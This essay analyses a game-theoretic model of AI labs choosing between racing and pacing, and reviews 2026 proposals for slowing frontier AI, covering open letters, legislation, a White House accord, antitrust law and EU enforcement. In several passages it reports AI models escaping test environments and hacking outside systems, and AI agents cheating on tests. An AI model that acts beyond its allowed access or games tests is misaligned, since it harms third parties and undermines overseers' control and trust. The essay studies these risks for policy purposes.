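The labs in Gan's model choose one pace and keep it. Real companies watch each other and adjust. This can help restraint, because a company that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms that behave this way would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

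### Racing, pacing and the danger that decides between them

A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, which range from zero to one. Safety knowledge sets a threshold that rises at a constant speed *g*, also between zero and one. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but it can then happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up with them.

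In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate *e*^(*αA* − *βB*) until a disaster happens. Here *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* measures how much it loses from its rival's. By assumption, *α* is larger than *β*, so two firms that advance together both earn more.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race a little further but then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, they race while below the threshold, move at speed *g* once they reach it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If they are far above it, they race, since they would lose too much by waiting for safety.

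Which strategy can last depends on the effective hazard. In the model, the danger may grow as the firms pull ahead of safety. The effective hazard is the constant level of danger that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value to the firms as the actual danger does.

Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* a year to a firm's capability. If both firms race, the extra progress raises each firm's profit at a rate of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because each loses part of its gain to the other. They are better off pacing when the danger costs them at least that much, and the pacing strategy is an equilibrium under the same condition:

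effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

A firm loses more by slowing down when its rival will race regardless. It gives up progress worth (1 − *g*)*α*, while the rival gives up nothing. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. If time is measured in years, profits grow 2.7-fold a year when both firms race. The table also shows a lower and a higher hazard, with the value of pacing together set at 100.

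| Effective hazard | Chance of disaster within a year, if constant | Value of racing together | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 104 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 59% | 86 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.1 | 67% | 81 | Pacing only |

At 0.9 the firms are in a kind of stag hunt, in which both prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and slows down. If its rival follows the pacing strategy, the rival catches up and both then advance safely. If the rival always races, the leader's payoff is about 85 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 86 if it races at once, so it races.

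Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and at a constant hazard of 0.4 the only equilibrium changes from racing to pacing. But if the danger grows gradually with the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium when the danger is small enough, however close *g* gets to 1.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes no more than about 45 days. Otherwise, both race. The example discounts future profits very steeply, and more patient firms would wait longer, but an industry that starts too late can still miss its chance to hold back.

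The firms in the model have an advantage over real companies because they know exactly where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass. They also have no third competitor that cares less about the danger. But they count only their own lost profits, and a company that also cared about harm to the public would have more reason to hold back.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Pacing without an agreement works because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to respond. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's progress only after a fixed lag. During a lag of *L*, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) over a rival that is still pacing. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, it can no longer undo that lead.

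With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing lasts only if this lag is no longer than about seven months. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about one month. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing lasts however long the lag is, because racing would be too dangerous even for a firm that nobody was watching.

The model assumes that a hidden AI system is harmless until its developer deploys it. That assumption now looks too generous. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from tests.

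Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. They name METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

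Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, since rivals would want to copy details of how AI accelerates research. But rivals that can't see the evidence have to trust METR's conclusion, and they learn little about how Anthropic achieved its pace, which they might need to know to judge the next few months.

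An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by publishing only a measure of speed, with no methods. Even that may not slow a race, because a rival that learns the leader has doubled its pace may speed up too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same risk among states that discover they are nearly level. The estimate was still useful, because METR also judged that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration, so a rival relying on that report would have been misled.

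### Calls to slow down

The 2026 proposals could make pacing more likely by changing what companies expect of one another, what they can see, or what they gain by racing.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, mostly affects expectations. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted "the option to buy time", as Reece (2026) quotes the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. The number of signatories later rose to 1,386.

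Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Their support matters in the middle range of danger, where each company's choice depends on what it expects of the others. A company that privately wanted to slow down now knew that senior people at its rivals wanted at least the means to do so. But signing a letter is easy, and most of the signatories don't decide how fast their companies move.

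The request for tools in the frontier lab employees' open letter could matter more than the signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues that companies and governments must prepare to cooperate, because otherwise they will find cooperation impossible or have to use much worse methods.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Support from the other chief executives made it easier for each to believe that the rest would follow. Anthropic later delayed a training run, which was stronger evidence than any of these statements because the company lost time by doing so.

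In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between METR's monitoring and bank supervision, because bank supervisors can rely on serious government penalties.

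Fudenberg and Koh's model supports Karpf's objection at low levels of danger, where firms race no matter how well they can monitor each other. At moderate levels, monitoring can help even without a regulator, because a firm that speeds up risks a race with its rival. But that threat protects only the firms' own interests, so it gives neither firm a reason to prevent harm that falls entirely on the public.

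### Amodei's plan for a law

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its headings as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei would also let the government block risky training.

Besides changing expectations, placing evaluators inside the companies would shorten the time a firm can race unseen, and the speed limit would reduce what a firm gains by racing. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The two measures depend on each other, since only somebody inside a company can see which models its researchers are using.

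A speed limit can help even if it is above the safe pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, suppose the law lowers each firm's top speed from 1 to 0.75, while safety still advances at 0.5. By the model's formulas, the cutoffs for the effective hazard fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. At a constant hazard of 0.4, racing was the only equilibrium before, but now the firms could also sustain pacing. The law would make racing less rewarding than pacing together, without forcing the firms to pace.

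A waiting period would probably delay companies by less than its full length, because they could keep using older models in their research and schedule the wait to overlap with work they had to do anyway. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the safety problem is harder than Amodei assumes, 90 days may not give researchers enough time to solve it.

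David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing established companies of asking for rules that protect them from competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite a similar warning from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz.

Parts of the plan could have this effect. An audit that costs €10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company that earns €50 billion, but 10% from one that earns €100 million. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller companies were already unhappy about a voluntary model-review framework that the White House discussed with the leading companies in August.

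The speed limit is less open to the charge of entrenching the leaders, because it restricts the companies with the strongest models most and gives followers time to catch up. Whether the whole plan entrenches the leaders depends on who has to comply. Lawmakers could exempt small companies that are far from the frontier, but exempting any company whose model is nearly as dangerous as the leaders' would defeat the plan's purpose.

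A rule can both protect incumbents and reduce danger. In Gan's model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer competitors mean a safer race. A rule that keeps newcomers out may therefore make the race safer, as its supporters say, while giving a few companies the concentrated power that advocates of open weights fear. Such a rule could work even if Anthropic would profit from it, but that profit is a good reason for someone else to write the rule.

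### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September is about two pages long. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they follow people's intentions, during training and after release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
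- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and auditors

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of this limits how fast they develop AI, and Gan's model implies that such an agreement would not slow the race. Better controls could still reduce the danger at a given speed and, in Fudenberg and Koh's terms, might help safety advance faster.

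The accord does little to reassure rivals. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so a competitor may learn nothing about hidden progress. The internal team can also fail if executives ignore it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

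Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

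The companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such assessments, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm could benefit from strict rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

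### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

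The G20 compact could reach countries whose companies would never sign an American accord. The G20 includes both the United States and China, whose bilateral talks have not produced a limit on development. Disclosing incidents would also give governments some warning of how other countries' systems behave. But the proposal doesn't limit the pace of development, and the G20's 21 members may need vague wording to reach agreement. A promise to keep humans in control doesn't specify how much testing a company must do before it trains a stronger model.

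Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Agreeing on principles first avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but Britain would enter the negotiations without a working law for others to copy.

### What any common limit needs

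A limit on several companies needs a way to check that they obey it. Testing a released model is fairly easy. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats this as a first step towards deeper cooperation. A limit on speed is harder to check, because the activity that matters happens before release. An inspector would need to see training runs, internal uses of models and research plans, all of which a company has good commercial reasons to hide.

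The limit must also cover developers that would rather not sign. The accord leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese company. An open-weight developer about three months behind the leaders could catch up if they stopped entirely for 90 days and it kept working. Amodei's waiting period is milder than a complete halt, and a follower that learns from the leaders' outputs might slow down too. But if a follower catches up and ignores the danger, the leaders lose their reason to wait, and repeated delays by a few companies could leave the developers with the weakest protections at the frontier.

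Competition law is another obstacle in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they generally condemn agreements between rivals to restrict output without weighing the benefits. Felstead applies these rules to four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a company that finds a dangerous capability pauses, as do other developers working on similar models.

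| How the pause comes about | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk that a court treats it as an illegal limit on output |
| Each company promises a shared auditor to pause when told | Some risk, but the companies could argue for a full weighing of benefits |
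| A law requires the pause | None |

Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat rivals' unspoken coordination as a violation in itself. Two firms that pace in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, each watching the other and choosing for itself, should therefore be fairly safe legally. But in the middle range of danger, firms that are already racing may need to talk before they can trust each other to slow down. A court could take those talks as evidence that the firms slowed down under an illegal agreement rather than by separate decisions.

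OpenAI's charter shows how hard it can be to distinguish a company's own decision from an agreement with a rival. The company promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Stopping could count as OpenAI's own decision, but assisting would probably require the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the arrangement might then count as an agreement to limit output.

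Even a weak antitrust case could deter companies from cooperating on safety, because private parties and state governments can sue, not just federal authorities. Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation they allow. That guidance would help with joint tests and shared incident reports. For a pause, a legal requirement is safer than a pact between companies, which gives them a respectable reason to ask for regulation.

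Finally, the expected penalty for cheating must exceed the expected gain. If a company expects to earn €2 billion by breaking a limit and thinks inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must be above €4 billion to deter it. A smaller fine can work if detection is more likely, so better monitoring and higher penalties can partly substitute for each other.

### What European law already binds

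The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine such models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026).

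For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. That would not deter the company in the example above, but losing access to European customers might. This threat also works on American and Chinese companies that have signed nothing, as long as they want to sell in Europe. It works less well on a developer that gives its model away, because people can keep using copies they have already downloaded.

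European law regulates how developers manage risk but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. It may not apply to some of the research that a speed limit would need to cover. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after their models got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026). The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a company could race internally and wouldn't have to meet its European duties until it put the model on the market.

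American states have their own laws. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three of them called recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". Like the European law, the state laws set minimum standards for companies' safety practices, and a company that meets them can still develop its next model as fast as it likes.

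### Using the lag to strengthen defences

If governments can't agree on a common limit, they can accept that capabilities will spread and use the months before that happens to strengthen their defenses. Defenders would get the strongest models first, repair the weaknesses they can, and prepare to recover from attacks they fail to prevent. This needs far less trust between rivals than a common limit does, since a country that secures its hospitals is safer whatever other countries do.

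The strategy is enough for a given capability when defenders can find a weakness, fix it and install the fix before attackers get the capability, and when society can recover from the attacks that still succeed. Many software flaws meet these conditions. If attackers are five months behind, a hospital that needs one month to find its weak points and three to repair them finishes with a month to spare. A water company that needs eight months is exposed for three, and may have to disconnect some systems from the internet in the meantime.

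Defenders can also fall behind when the lag before attackers get each new capability stays the same. Suppose each capability requires four months of repairs, attackers get it five months after it appears, and the same staff have to deal with each capability in turn. If a new one appears every three months, they finish the first two repairs in time, the third a month late and the fifth three months late. If a new one appears every four months, they finish every repair with a month to spare. Even a modest slowdown at the frontier could therefore determine whether defenders keep up, so governments that choose adaptation still have a reason to want pacing.

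More time doesn't help defenders prepare where no good defence exists, as may be the case with an AI-designed disease. Filtering closed models and removing dangerous material from open ones are still useful there, even if they only delay attackers, because they postpone the harm.

The lag also doesn't protect anyone from a model that escapes its developer's control. That danger starts with the first company to build the model, possibly before outsiders know it exists. Defenders can secure their own systems in advance, but only the developer, or a government able to stop the developer, can keep the model from running until it is safe.
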